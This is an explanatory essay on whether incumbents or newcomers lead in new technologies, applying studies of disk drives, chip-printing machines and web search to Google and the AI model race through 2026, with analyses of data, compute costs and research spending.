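Disk drives came in generations with progressively smaller disks, from 14 inches across to 8, 5.25, 3.5 and 2.5. For each new size, a manufacturer had to build new assembly lines and work out how to arrange the parts. Only about half of the incumbents ever moved to a new generation, and those that did were roughly two years behind the entrants. Igami focused on the change from 5.25-inch to 3.5-inch drives because both went into desktop computers and competed for the same buyers. His source, the trade yearbook DISK/TREND, also listed firms that had announced a drive but not yet shipped one, so he could see who had tried to enter.

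He first used prices and sales to estimate how readily buyers would switch from one drive size to the other. The more readily they would switch, the more an incumbent's new drive would reduce sales of its old one. Simply comparing prices and sales understates the effect of price on demand, because appealing drives tend to cost more and also sell well. Correcting for this, partly by using prices in other regions, more than tripled his estimate of that effect.

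Igami then assumed that each firm shipped the number of drives that maximized its profit, and worked backward to estimate what a drive cost to make. The cost of a new drive fell by about 6% a year. From demand and costs, he could calculate what any firm would have earned in any year, against any number of competitors.

He then estimated the sunk cost of innovating, the one-time cost of moving to the new generation. Company accounts don't report this cost in a usable form, so he looked for the values that best explained firms' choices to enter, switch, stay put or leave. On the model's scale, the estimates were 1.99 for incumbents and 4.60 for entrants. Innovating was therefore cheaper for incumbents, contrary to the popular picture of old firms as clumsy.

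However, an entrant's cost in that comparison includes setting up a whole business, and the model values selling the business at 4.00. Subtracting that leaves only 0.60 as the cost of the innovation itself, so entrants may have been better at innovating. Igami leans toward this reading.

Finally, he simulated the industry's history with one motive removed at a time. The table shows the average gap, over the first half of the period, between the share of entrants and the share of incumbents that had adopted the new drive.

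| Simulation | Gap, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| All motives present | 10.32 |
| No cannibalization | 5.27 |
| No preemption | 16.45 |
| Same sunk cost for everyone | 51.73 |

To remove cannibalization, Igami split each incumbent into a division that made only old drives and an independent venture that could develop new ones regardless of the effect on the old. By the draft's figures, this closed 49% of the gap. To remove preemption, he had firms ignore their own influence on what rivals did, and the incumbents fell further behind. When he set everyone's sunk cost to 3.30, at most two incumbents ever made the new drive.

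The timing of the switches also reflects preemption. In the model, an incumbent's chance of switching in a given year rose to 37% just before demand took off in 1988, then fell to 1%. By then about a dozen firms were making 3.5-inch drives, and another could expect too little profit to justify the cost. Incumbents that switched survived at a higher rate than entrants. At the peak, seven incumbents and ten entrants were making the new drives, and four of the incumbents and three of the entrants remained in 1998.

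In another simulation, Igami tested preemption under the conditions that Gilbert and Newbery assumed, with a rule announced before 1981 that only the first firms to make 3.5-inch drives could ever make them. Seven of the 11 incumbents switched immediately, and no entrant got in. Such clear exclusive rights are rare. The Scottish firm Rodime patented the idea of a 3.5-inch drive in 1986, and several rivals paid for licenses, but an appeals court rejected some of the patent's claims in 1995.

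The study's main weakness as a guide to other transitions is that its model assumes every firm correctly foresees future demand and costs. The industry also shared a rough plan of which disk sizes were coming. Igami therefore measured how long incumbents delay when they know what is coming, and left out firms that misjudge the technology, a mistake central to most research on capabilities.

### When old skills stop helping

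Michael Tushman and Philip Anderson made the basic distinction in 1986 between breakthroughs that enhance existing firms' competence by building on what they already know and breakthroughs that destroy it by requiring different skills. According to AcaWiki's *Technological discontinuities and organizational environments*, they tested the idea on airlines, cement and minicomputers, following each industry from its birth to 1980. Existing firms introduced the competence-enhancing breakthroughs, and new firms introduced the competence-destroying ones. The second finding, which matters most here, rests on only two industries, because airlines had no competence-destroying breakthrough.

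Kodak faced the destructive kind of transition. King (2017), in *The Theory of Disruptive Innovation*, notes that the company tried hard to compete in digital cameras and at one time had 28% of North American sales. But it had great advantages in making film and none in digital sensors or electronics. Its rival Fujifilm used its skill with chemicals and thin films in other markets, such as coatings for flat screens, and digital cameras came to only about 5% of its $21 billion business. Post offices likewise had no real ability to respond when email arrived.

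By contrast, a 2002 study of disk drives by Andrew King and Christopher Tucci found that firms with more experience of earlier drive sizes were more likely to enter the next one. Simple inertia would have produced the opposite pattern. Their finding agrees with Igami's estimate that incumbents had a cheaper route into the new generation, although half of them still stayed out.

The clearest example of incumbents trying and failing comes from machines that print circuits onto silicon chips. In *Architectural Innovation*, Henderson and Clark (1990) collected data on research spending and sales for every product development project in the industry from 1962 to 1986, and interviewed more than a hundred people. They argue that distinctions like Tushman and Anderson's miss what they call architectural changes, which are changes in how familiar parts fit together. For a company that makes ceiling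 fans, central air conditioning would be a radical change. A portable fan would be an architectural one, because the blade, motor and controls are much the same but affect one another in new ways.

Architectural changes cause trouble for incumbents because companies organize around an established design. Each component has its own team, and engineers stop thinking about why the components fit together as they do. They may then mistake a new arrangement of the components for a small improvement. The chip-printing industry went through four of these changes, and a new firm took the lead each time. Perkin-Elmer had 78% of scanning machine sales but 10% of sales of the first "steppers" that replaced them. GCA had 55% of sales of those first steppers but 12% of sales of the next generation.

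Kasper Instruments, for example, had about half of the market for contact aligners, which press a patterned mask against the silicon before exposing it to light. In 1973 it introduced the first machine that could also hold the mask slightly away from the silicon, which avoided damaging either. Customers rarely used the feature. The gap has to be exact and even, so the mechanism that sets it has to work closely with the rest of the machine, but Kasper had treated that mechanism as a minor part. Canon's later version looked much the same but worked far better. Kasper left the industry in 1981.

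Henderson and Clark found that in nearly every case the established leader had invested heavily in the next generation, which is hard to explain by the replacement effect. Citing Henderson's research, Gans (2016), in *When innovations threaten the organizational model*, reports that new entrants took more than half the market on average in the first year of each wave, while an incumbent that was first with a new design took only 7%. Gans says Canon was an exception and kept its market share throughout because its teams worked across several generations of machine. But by Henderson and Clark's figures, Canon stayed in the business and lost its lead, with 67% of proximity aligners, 21% of scanners and 9% of the first steppers.

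In typesetting, an incumbent stayed dominant even though it was slow to adopt a new technology and built the wrong machine first. Mary Tripsas studied about a century of the industry's history, starting with Ottmar Mergenthaler's invention of the Linotype in 1886. The technology changed three times, from hot metal to photography, then to cathode ray tubes, then to lasers. When photographic machines appeared, according to Gans, Intertype got to market first by fitting the new technology into its existing design. Mergenthaler's company failed at its first attempt, hired people who knew the technology and took ten years to produce a machine. It remained a dominant firm because it owned typefaces such as Helvetica, which newspapers and publishers needed to keep the look of their pages and could get only by buying its machines.

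Mergenthaler's typefaces were complementary assets, which are the things a firm needs besides the invention to profit from it. *Technological Discontinuities and Complementary Assets* proposes that when a new technology destroys existing skills, incumbents should do worse if anyone can buy the assets needed to sell it, and better if those assets are specialized, as the typefaces were. Specialized assets can also lead entrants to work with incumbents instead of replacing them. Gans, Matt Marx and David Hsu studied more than 50 years of speech recognition start-ups. New entrants introduced most of the technologies that began as cheap and inferior, but typically ended up selling themselves to incumbents or cooperating with them. OpenAI and Anthropic have similar arrangements with the large cloud companies, but have kept control of their research.

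Television is the best case for incumbents. In *Dominance by Birthright* (2000), Steven Klepper and Kenneth Simons traced the nearly 180 firms that made television sets in the United States after the Second World War. Many had never made radios, and none of those won a large share of the market. Larger and more experienced radio makers were more likely to enter and tended to last longer. Television was a much bigger technical change than a new gap in a chip-printing machine, but incumbents did better in it because radio makers could reuse their circuit designers, factories and dealers. Chip makers bought whichever machine printed best, so an aligner company's old customer relationships gave it little protection.

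### Knowing the conditions beforehand

Researchers developed most of these explanations after they knew who had won. A forecaster has to judge whether a coming change is competence-destroying or architectural before the outcome is known. Henderson and Clark describe these distinctions as matters of degree, and their theory implies that an incumbent's own engineers are the most likely to misjudge the change.

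Christensen's forecast about the iPhone is the best-known failure. In a 2007 interview, he said his theory predicted that Apple would not succeed with the phone, because existing phone makers had strong reasons to fight it. The forecast was a fair use of the theory, since the iPhone was an expensive product for customers who already had phones. That made it a sustaining innovation, and incumbents usually win those. Within a few years Nokia and BlackBerry had collapsed. King reports that Christensen later called the iPhone disruptive, but to personal computers rather than to other phones.

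Gans offers a third reading, in which the iPhone was an architectural change that BlackBerry couldn't match without redesigning its phones from the ground up. This is plausible, but he proposed it nine years after the iPhone came out. He also counts Samsung among the newer firms that could adapt, although Samsung had been selling mobile phones for years and would be an incumbent by most definitions. People still disagree about what kind of innovation the iPhone was, and a forecast made in 2007 would have depended on the answer.

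Raynor's blind test on ventures at Intel looks more encouraging, but so few of the ventures survived that always predicting failure would have been right about 90% of the time. They also all belonged to one incumbent, so the test can't show whether incumbents beat entrants. King, who seems to be discussing the same study, thinks it might support the narrower idea that firms are better at innovations that suit their existing business.

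A fairer procedure would be to replace labels such as "disruptive" with questions that have checkable answers at the time:

- How much of the incumbent's profit would the new product threaten?
- Is a credible rival already selling it?
- Can the incumbent reuse its engineers, factories and sales channels?
- Does it own something that customers need and can't get elsewhere?

A forecaster asking these questions about language models in 2020 would have found that Google had a great deal of profit at stake, that no rival was yet selling a popular chatbot, that Google's engineers and computers were ideal for the work, and that it owned a search engine and a phone operating system used by billions. These answers suggest that Google would move late but be hard to push out. Microsoft had only a few percent of web searches, so the threat to its existing profit was small. As the questions would have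 predicted, it moved earlier, putting a chatbot into its Bing search engine in February 2023, before Google had released one to the public.

These questions work less well for other companies. IBM and Amazon had little search revenue to protect and large computing businesses, but neither has led, so having no reason to hold back evidently isn't enough. It is also easy to choose good questions once the answers are known, and nobody appears to have published this set of answers in 2020.

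### Google from 2017 to 2026

In June 2017, eight researchers at Google published the design of the transformer, the type of neural network behind today's language models. The transformer did not make Google's existing strengths obsolete. The company had the researchers, the data and its own AI chips, and by October 2019 it was using a transformer called BERT to help its search engine understand queries. This also fits the incentive explanation, because better search earned Google more money from a product it already had.

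Google was much slower with chatbots. It announced a conversational model called LaMDA in May 2021 but gave the public only limited access to it. Search brought in $162 billion of parent company Alphabet's $283 billion revenue in 2022, mostly from advertising, and a chatbot that answers the question directly leaves less room for ads. Jeff Dean, then head of Google's AI research, gave staff a different reason in December 2022, saying that the company had to be more conservative than a start-up because wrong answers could damage its reputation.

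The two reasons are hard to separate, since both come from having an established business to protect. The worry about reputation was also justified. When an advertisement for Google's chatbot, Bard, contained a factual error in February 2023, Alphabet lost about $100 billion in market value in a day. OpenAI's chatbot also made frequent mistakes, but the company suffered no comparable loss.

Google had built a chatbot and decided not to release it widely, so the evidence for this step favors incentives over the alternative explanation, that Google failed to see what it had. The alternative has a close parallel in RCA, whose engineers built a prototype portable transistor radio in the 1950s. As Henderson and Clark recount, the company saw little reason to pursue it, and Sony entered the American market with radios made under license from RCA, much as OpenAI built its GPT models on Google's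 transformer. Reinganum's uncertainty probably mattered as well, because until late 2022 nobody had shown that hundreds of millions of people would use a chatbot.

ChatGPT's release in November 2022 removed that uncertainty. In the invented profit example, a rival's success if Google waited went from unlikely to nearly certain, and waiting became the less profitable choice. Google's behavior changed within weeks. Co-founder Sergey Brin returned to urge staff on, the company announced Bard in February 2023, and in April it merged its two main AI laboratories, Google Brain and DeepMind. The first Gemini model followed in December. This change is the strongest evidence in the story for the incentive explanation, because Google's skills and resources were much the same in January 2023 as in October 2022.

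Google had reason to fear cannibalization, but it was slow to arrive, and Google's search revenue rose to $198 billion in 2024. Unlike Igami's firms, which could foresee their future sales exactly, Google had to guess, and it seems to have overestimated the damage, at least in the short run.

Incentives can't explain why Google took so long to catch up. It had every reason to hurry from the end of 2022, but it didn't regain the lead until November 2025, when Gemini 3 briefly overtook its competitors. Mergenthaler's ten years of work on a photographic typesetter are a better comparison. People kept using Google's search engine and phones in the meantime, so the company could survive being behind.

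Google then fell behind again, and neither incentives nor a lack of resources explains this well. *Inside the Google executive moves that led to its big AI reshuffle* (Cai, 2026), a Reuters investigation based on interviews with seven people who knew about Gemini's development, reported that new models from Anthropic and OpenAI soon left Google trying to catch up again. In April 2026 Brin told hundreds of employees that DeepMind had to move faster. By August the company had delayed its new flagship model by two months because internal tests showed it still trailed rivals in areas such as coding.

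Four of Cai's sources blamed structural problems inside the company. DeepMind had pursued a wider range of research than its rivals, and it competed with Google's cloud division for the company's limited supply of AI chips. An earlier Reuters investigation found that DeepMind's chief, Demis Hassabis, worked against some projects that might have brought in revenue or helped Google in the AI race. His allies denied that he neglected the business. This evidence supports an organizational version of the capability explanation, though most of it comes from anonymous insiders explaining a disappointment after the fact.

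On August 5, 2026, Google reorganized. Hassabis became DeepMind's chair, with fewer management duties, and his deputy, Koray Kavukcuoglu, took over. Gemini's two original technical leads left to found a company. Google also moved some of DeepMind's nontechnical teams into its corporate structure.

The reorganization bears on an old disagreement about how incumbents should respond to a new technology. Christensen favored separate units, which could help because splitting incumbents in two closed about half of their gap in Igami's simulation. Gans recommends integration for architectural changes, because new knowledge has to reach the main business. DeepMind was unusually independent when Google bought it, but Google gradually reduced that independence. Independence didn't remove the replacement effect, because Google's headquarters still controlled the search engine and most of the ways to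 reach users. Google took the lead only after combining its laboratories, which mildly favors Gans, but it later lost the lead with the same combined laboratory.

Google's recovery with Gemini 4 in the autumn, from tenth place on the Intelligence Index to first in about nine weeks, came too soon for the reorganization to explain much of it. The flagship was already in internal testing before August 5, and according to Cai, Kavukcuoglu had been overseeing model development for more than a year. An organization's incentives and habits change over years. They can help explain why Google released a chatbot late and why it was able to return to the front, but the release dates of competing models are a simpler explanation for such quick swings.

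## What a data advantage predicts

Many people expected Google to stay ahead because it had the most data, a simpler reason than incentives or skills. By 2018 Google had twenty years of records of what people searched for and which results they clicked. A new search engine starts without any, so its results are worse, few people use it, and it collects little data to improve with. Meanwhile, every search on Google helps it answer later ones. In what technology companies call a data flywheel, more users produce more data, which improves the product and attracts more users.

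### The feedback loop and its conditions

Klein, Kurmangaliyeva and colleagues (2025), in *How Important Are User-Generated Data for Search Result Quality?*, summarize a model by Jens Prüfer and Christoph Schottmüller that formalizes this argument. In the model, a firm with more user data pays less for each improvement. A small rival with a cleverer algorithm could launch a better product, but the leader could copy it cheaply and get ahead again. Investors foresee this and don't fund the rival, and because the leader knows that, it has little need to innovate either.

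Others have applied the idea to AI. *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models* (Vipra and Korinek, 2023) lists data among the scarce inputs that push the market for the most capable models toward monopoly. *The Memory Wars* (2025) predicts a winner-take-all market for AI assistants that remember their users, because each conversation makes the assistant more useful to that user and harder to leave.

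The loop protects a firm only if rivals can't get its data or a good substitute, the data is relevant to the new task as well as the old one, and a firm that already has a great deal of data still gains noticeably from more. Yahoo had far more users than Google in 1998 but still lost web search. Google ranked pages largely by the links between them, which anyone could collect by crawling the web, so Yahoo's extra users gave it no advantage in the data that mattered.

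### What doubling the data buys

In many machine-learning tasks, error falls with the amount of training data according to a power law:

error = *a* × *n*^(−*b*)

Here *n* is the number of training examples, *a* depends on the method and the problem, and *b* sets how quickly the error falls. Hestness, Narang and colleagues (2017) measured *b* at the Chinese search company Baidu in *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically*. They trained networks on slices of the same dataset, roughly doubling the slice each time and enlarging the network to suit. They found that *b* was about 0.066 for predicting the next word in a text and 0.309 for naming the object in a photograph.

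| | Predicting words, *b* = 0.066 | Classifying images, *b* = 0.309 |
|---|---|---|
| Error with twice the data | 4.5% lower | 19% lower |
| Error with ten times the data | 14% lower | 51% lower |
| Data needed to halve the error | 36,000 times as much | 9.4 times as much |

A firm with ten times its rival's labeled photographs would make about half as many mistakes, which customers would notice. The same lead in text improves the model much less. The two columns aren't quite comparable, since the image figure counts wrong answers and the text figure measures how badly the model predicted each word. Small gains in word prediction can still matter, and OpenAI found that they brought steady improvement across a wide range of language tasks. The networks of 2017 were also tiny by current standards.

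Hestness and colleagues found that better methods lowered the whole curve without changing *b*. In one test on text, a different training algorithm cut the error by about 5%. At that task's *b* of roughly 0.094, a firm would have needed about 70% more data for the same gain. A newcomer with a better method can therefore make up for a moderate shortage of data, especially where *b* is small.

### Experiments on web search

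Web search should be the flywheel's best case, because a search engine's click data is private and directly relevant to later searches. But engines with more data also have better engineers, so comparing engines can't show how much the data helps. Klein and colleagues avoided this problem with help from Cliqz, a small search engine in Munich. In April 2020, Cliqz kept its algorithm fixed and varied only the amount of user data it could draw on.

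Cliqz produced results for 5,000 German users' queries at twelve levels of data, from 0.1% of its records to all of them. Research assistants and several hundred online workers then rated the results for 493 of the queries on a seven-point scale, without knowing which engine had produced them. For popular queries, quality stopped improving once Cliqz had about 20% of its data, and its results were about as good as Google's. For rare queries, which made up 74% of the traffic, quality was much lower and was still rising when Cliqz used all its data.

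That is good causal evidence that additional data matters for a small search engine. As Klein and colleagues acknowledge, it doesn't show that Cliqz would have caught up with Google if given Google's records. Shortly after the experiment, Cliqz announced that it was closing. Klein and colleagues also cite an experiment in China in which a small search engine lost access to the market leader's search suggestions. Clicks on its own suggestions fell by a modest 4.6%.

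Bing, the second-largest engine, is a better stand-in for a well-funded rival. Allcott, Castillo and colleagues followed 43,991 search terms that were new to Bing and measured how often users clicked the top result as searches accumulated (*Sources of Market Power in Web Search*, 2026). Each doubling of searches raised that rate by about the same small amount. They estimate that going from one search to 5,000 adds about six percentage points, and that giving Bing all of Google's data would raise its average click rate only from 23.5% to 24.8%.

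Allcott and colleagues also tested the other half of the loop, in which better quality brings more users. In a field experiment with 2,354 people, they paid some Google users to try Bing and reversed the order of Bing's results for some of them. Those users noticed that the results were worse, but Bing's share fell by only 3.4 percentage points, and the estimate was noisy enough to be consistent with either no effect or a fall of about nine points. In a simulation that combined the two halves, sharing Google's data with Bing left Google's share of American desktop searches unchanged at 88.9%. Making Bing the default engine in every browser cut Google's share by 39 points.

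Allcott and colleagues call their estimate of the value of data the most speculative part of the study, because it rests on new search terms and strong assumptions, but it fits the Cliqz result. Cliqz had so little data that more would have helped it a lot, while Bing already had enough that more would have helped little. User data seems to protect an incumbent against very small entrants, but much less against a rival that already has millions of users. Google's default position in browsers, a complementary asset, protected it far more than its user data did.

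### Why language models weakened the advantage

Language models made exclusive data less important, because their developers could get most of what they needed from the public web. A developer first trains the model to predict the next word in a huge body of text, a stage called pretraining. The text has to be varied and informative, but it doesn't have to come from the developer's own customers. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), *Scaling Language Models* (2021) and *LLaMA* (Touvron, Lavril and colleagues, 2023) report the mixes of text that three early developers used. The GPT-3 column adds up to slightly over 100% because of rounding.

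| Source of text | GPT-3 (OpenAI) | Gopher (DeepMind) | LLaMA (Meta) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web pages | 82% | 57% | 82% |
| Books | 16% | 28.5% | 4.5% |
| Wikipedia | 3% | 2% | 4.5% |
| News | not listed | 9.5% | not listed |
| Program code | not listed | 3% | 4.5% |
| Scientific papers and question-and-answer sites | not listed | not listed | 4.5% |

None of these mixes lists private messages, search logs or shopping records. Most of the web pages in GPT-3's and LLaMA's mixes came from Common Crawl, a free archive run by a non-profit. Meta had billions of users when it trained LLaMA but chose to use only public data. The 13-billion-parameter version of LLaMA still beat GPT-3 on most tests with less than a tenth as many parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model). The largest version was competitive with Google's PaLM, which was about eight times its size. *Llama 2* (2023), published later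 that year, states that its training data also contains nothing from Meta's products or services.

Outsiders could get the same text. *RedPajama* (2024) reports an effort to rebuild LLaMA's corpus from its seven sources, following Meta's description. This required guessing at some details but did not require Meta's permission.

Apple and Tencent got as little from their users' data at this stage. *Evaluating Apple Intelligence's Writing Tools for Privacy* (2025) describes Apple's strict policy against training its models on users' personal data. Apple has sold itself on privacy, so using the data could have driven away customers, and simply counting users leaves out that constraint. Tencent's WeChat has had more than a billion users since 2018, but a Tencent team that wanted a code-completion model started from an open one made by DeepSeek.

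Books are the best counterexample. LLaMA trailed Google's and DeepMind's best models by a few points on a broad test of academic knowledge. Touvron and colleagues suggested that this was because Meta had used only 177 gigabytes of books and academic papers, while its rivals had used up to 2 terabytes of books. Google also had its own copy of the web, millions of scanned books and YouTube. So some incumbents did own relevant text, but their libraries helped them, not their customers' behavior.

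Published data mixes may be inaccurate. *Data Mixture Inference* (2024) tries to infer the mix of a model's training data from its tokenizer, the component that splits text into pieces before the model processes it. For LLaMA, the method confirmed the languages Meta had listed but estimated that about 23% of the data was books, compared with 4.5% in Meta's paper. Meta may have built the tokenizer from a different sample than it used to train the model, so this doesn't prove the published mix wrong.

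Secrecy is the bigger problem. *What Carries Forward?* (2026), an audit of what developers disclose, reports that Meta gave the full training data mix for the first LLaMA but described Llama 2's data only as a new mix of public sources. The claim that private data mattered little is therefore well supported up to 2023, but outsiders can't check it directly for the leading models of 2026.

### Whether data has regained its value since 2024

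Several kinds of scarce data have become important since then. Website owners now charge for text that developers used to take freely, and developers do much more training after pretraining, on material that the public web doesn't contain.

**Licensed text.** OpenAI chose many of the web pages for its early models by following links that Reddit's users had posted, which cost it nothing. By 2024 Reddit was selling its data, and OpenAI announced a deal with it that May. *User Privacy and Large Language Models* (2025), a review of six developers' privacy policies, found that Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta said they licensed data from other companies, and it noted press reports that Google had licensed Reddit's. Licensing therefore favors incumbents and current leaders over followers that can't afford it, but it doesn't favor one rich company over another unless the data's owner sells exclusive rights.

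**Examples written by experts.** Developers pay programmers, doctors and lawyers to write model answers and grade the model's attempts. *Echo* (Dong, Liang and colleagues, 2026) describes such data as expensive to scale and limited by what its writers know. Money buys access to this data too, but the suppliers usually work for several developers. In June 2025 Meta paid $14.3 billion for 49% of Scale AI, one of the largest suppliers. Scale's other customers could turn to its competitors, and Meta was not among the top three developers in November 2026. Expert data mildly favors whoever has the most cash, whether an incumbent or a backed entrant.

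**Training environments** are practice tasks, such as a broken program to repair, in which a computer can check whether the model succeeded. The model makes thousands of attempts, and training strengthens whatever worked. In January 2025 DeepSeek used this approach on mathematics and programming problems to produce R1, a strong reasoning model, without a large base of customers to learn from. An incumbent with its own office software could build realistic tasks from it, but a rival can build imitations. The method mainly requires computing power and skill at designing tasks. Current leaders probably gain the most, because a stronger model makes more useful attempts, but followers can use the method too, as DeepSeek did with R1.

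Usage logs from coding assistants are the nearest thing in AI to the original flywheel, and Dong and colleagues give the best public measurements of it. Their assistant suggests code while a programmer types. If the programmer changes or ignores a suggestion, the system records the code that ends up there once the programmer has finished with that spot. A second model trims this code to the length of a sensible suggestion and filters out bad examples. The researchers then train the assistant to produce the programmer's version from the start.

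Over five months at Tencent Cloud, the share of suggestions that programmers accepted rose from 25.7% to 35.7%. Among outside customers it rose from 25% to 37.6%. In a separate test on Python code, quality kept improving as the number of examples grew from 30,000 to 200,000, with no sign of a plateau. Dong and colleagues conclude that usage logs give whoever has the most users a "strategic moat".

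Their own numbers make that less certain. The main training set held 50,000 examples. More than 10,000 daily users made an average of 273 requests each, so the set was less than 2% of a single day's requests, and a much smaller company could have collected as many. The team also kept improving its methods during the five months, so the gain wasn't due to the data alone. And since the model did as well with outside customers, a rival could presumably learn much the same from a different group of programmers. The team had not yet tested agents that work for hours, where logs might be more useful.

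It also matters who holds the logs. *State of AI* (2026) studied traffic through OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many companies' models. OpenAI and Anthropic led in many programming tasks, although open models sometimes handled over 30% of all the text. When a customer runs an open model on its own computers, the model's developer sees none of the logs. Coding products can also withhold logs from the model's developer. Cursor, for example, combines models from several companies, so it sees what its users accept whichever model they use.

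Xu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *The Economics of AI Foundation Models*, model a company that builds a product on another developer's AI model. As the company learns that model's quirks, adapting it gets cheaper and switching to a rival becomes less attractive. The developer may charge less at first to encourage this learning. If the company can apply its experience to a rival's model, the developer finds it harder to keep the customer. Xu and colleagues hold the quality of the underlying models fixed, so this learning effect explains why a leader keeps customers but not why it would keep the best model.

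Coding logs favor current leaders, but Microsoft's record suggests that the effect is limited. Microsoft's subsidiary GitHub launched Copilot, the first widely used AI coding assistant, in 2021. The early logs from Copilot did not make Microsoft a frontier developer.

In distillation, a developer puts many questions to a strong model and trains a weaker one to imitate the answers. In 2023 a Stanford team used an OpenAI model to write 52,000 examples and trained Meta's smallest LLaMA on them, producing a chatbot called Alpaca. Vipra and Korinek mention Alpaca among the open models that had learned from closed ones. OpenAI said in January 2025 that it had evidence that DeepSeek had done something similar with OpenAI's models.

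Distillation favors followers. A leader can hide its training data, but it can't sell a model without showing customers its answers, and a follower can train on those answers to gain some of what the model learned from the data. Companies can forbid this in their terms and block suspicious accounts, which makes distillation harder but doesn't prevent it. It helps more with catching up than with overtaking, because the weaker model learns mostly what the stronger one can already do. This is consistent with the standings of late October 2026, when the best open-weight model was 12 points behind the leader on the Intelligence Index, but those scores don't show how much of its progress came from distillation.

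### What a forecaster could have known in 2018

A forecaster ranking companies by user data in 2018 would probably have listed Google, Facebook, Amazon, Microsoft, Apple, Tencent, Alibaba and Baidu. One of the eight was among the three frontier developers of November 2026, so the list had a precision of 13% and a recall of 33%. The other two frontier developers, OpenAI and Anthropic, had no customers to collect data from in 2018. The forecast that China's data would give it the lead, which was popular at the time, relied on the same reasoning.

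The reasoning was sensible for the AI of the time. In 2018 most commercial AI recognized images, ranked posts or predicted purchases, and companies trained it on large private collections of labeled examples. Hestness and colleagues had shown that ten times the data could halve the error in image recognition. The forecasters wrongly assumed that the next technology would need the same kind of data. They had some warning, because OpenAI trained its first GPT model on about 7,000 unpublished books in June 2018, and Baidu's measurements for text were already public.

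A more careful forecaster might have counted only the companies with their own copy of the web, such as Google, Microsoft and Baidu. That forecast would have been right about one in three, which is better, but the list is too short to prove much from. Google, first on nearly any list of data holders, did become a frontier developer, but it also had more money, computers and AI researchers than almost anyone else, so its success can't be credited to data alone.

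A data advantage measured in 2018 therefore deserved very little weight in a forecast for 2026, and almost none if it consisted of user records. Data may deserve more weight in forecasts made now. But the usage data that looks most valuable, logs of people working with coding agents, goes mainly to companies that already have good models, and a persistence forecast already favors those companies.

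## What cash and compute predict

Money is a more promising predictor than data because it buys compute, the computing power that trains and runs AI models, and more compute has fairly reliably produced better models. But a rich incumbent's advantage is also easier to copy than an advantage in user data, which stays with the company that collected it. A newcomer that raises the cash can rent the same machines.

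### How money turns into better models

In most past transitions, extra spending bought an uncertain amount of progress. The leading makers of chip-printing machines invested heavily in each new generation and still lost, because the money went into the wrong design. Language models have offered a more dependable return. In 2020 Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and colleagues, most of them at OpenAI, trained models of many sizes and found that the error in predicting text falls as a power law:

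error = *a* × *C*^(−0.05)

Here *C* is the training compute and *a* is a constant. Ten times the compute lowers the error by about 11%, and a hundred times by about 21%. Even small reductions matter for language tasks, and developers could estimate them from small runs before paying for a large one, which few investors in earlier technologies could do.

Competing at the frontier quickly became expensive. Cottier, Rahman and colleagues estimated in *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (2024) that the cost of the most compute-intensive training runs had grown by a factor of 2.4 a year since 2016, with a plausible range of 2.0 to 2.9. Eight years at that rate multiplies the cost by about 1,100. Chips and research staff were the largest costs for GPT-4 and Google's first Gemini, at tens of millions of dollars each. Energy made up 2–6% of the total.

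Stanford's AI Index for 2024 priced the compute for several well-known models at cloud rental rates.

| Date | Model | Developer | Estimated compute cost of the training run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | Transformer | Google | $900 |
| 2018 | BERT-Large | Google | $3,300 |
| 2020 | GPT-3 | OpenAI | $4.3 million |
| 2022 | PaLM | Google | $12 million |
| March 2023 | GPT-4 | OpenAI | $78 million |
| December 2023 | Gemini Ultra | Google | $191 million |

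The first two models were cheap even for their time, so the table exaggerates the growth. Poleg's *The price of the frontier* charts the most expensive run known at each date. It spreads the price of the hardware over its useful life, which gives lower figures than rental rates. By July 2026 the record was in the hundreds of millions of dollars, roughly ten times GPT-4's cost. That is a doubling each year, a little slower than the earlier trend, which would have produced an eighteenfold rise. The real record may be higher, because developers rarely publish the size of their newest runs. The largest run known to Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI spending, is still the one that produced Grok 4, which Elon Musk's company xAI (now SpaceXAI) released in July 2025.

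A final training run is also only a small part of what a developer spends on research compute. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research compute in 2024, of which only about $500 million went to the final runs of models it released. The rest paid for experiments, artificial training data and unreleased models. The Chinese start-ups MiniMax and Z.ai, which disclosed their spending when they went public in January 2026, put about 23% and 12% of their research compute into final runs.

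Total spending is therefore a better guide to what competing costs. Anthropic spent $433 million on compute and infrastructure in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*. This spending includes the cost of running models for customers. OpenAI spent $34 billion in 2025 and had revenue of $13 billion, as Stan (2026) reported in *OpenAI spent $34bn last year as it lines up for an IPO*.

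### Research budgets in 2018

If money predicts leadership, the companies that could spend the most in 2018 should rank highest in late 2026. Spearman's rank correlation, written ρ, measures how closely two rankings agree. It is 1 when they are identical, around 0 when they have nothing to do with each other, and −1 when one is the reverse of the other. With *n* firms and no ties, it depends only on *d*, the difference between a firm's two ranks:

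ρ = 1 − 6Σ*d*² / (*n*(*n*² − 1))

Firms that tie each take the average of the places they share. In that case ρ is the ordinary correlation between the two sets of ranks, *x* and *y*:

ρ = Σ(*x* − *x̄*)(*y* − *ȳ*) / √(Σ(*x* − *x̄*)² × Σ(*y* − *ȳ*)²)

The table ranks nine incumbents and OpenAI by the research spending in their accounts for 2018 or the nearest financial year. The 2026 ranks come from the Intelligence Index in mid-November. Companies on Artificial Analysis's charts but outside the top three share one rank, and companies missing from the charts share another. The calculations here use the formula for ties.

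| Company | Research spending, $ billion | Rank in 2018 | Position in November 2026 | Rank in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 28.8 | 1 | Not on the charts | 8 |
| Google (Alphabet) | 21.4 | 2 | 61 points | 2 |
| Microsoft | 14.7 | 3 | Not on the charts | 8 |
| Apple | 14.2 | 4 | Not on the charts | 8 |
| Meta (then Facebook) | 10.3 | 5 | Outside the top three | 4 |
| IBM | 5.4 | 6 | Not on the charts | 8 |
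| Alibaba | 3.6 | 7 | Outside the top three | 4 |
| Tencent | 3.5 | 8 | Outside the top three | 4 |
| Baidu | 2.3 | 9 | Not on the charts | 8 |
| OpenAI | Under 0.1 | 10 | 62 points | 1 |

The correlation is −0.32, so the bigger spenders tended to do slightly worse. Most of that is due to OpenAI, which had by far the smallest budget and which Musk and Sam Altman both said lacked the money to compete. Among the nine incumbents alone, the correlation is −0.04, which is close to zero. Ranking by cash instead would put Apple first, with $237 billion, and the result would be much the same.

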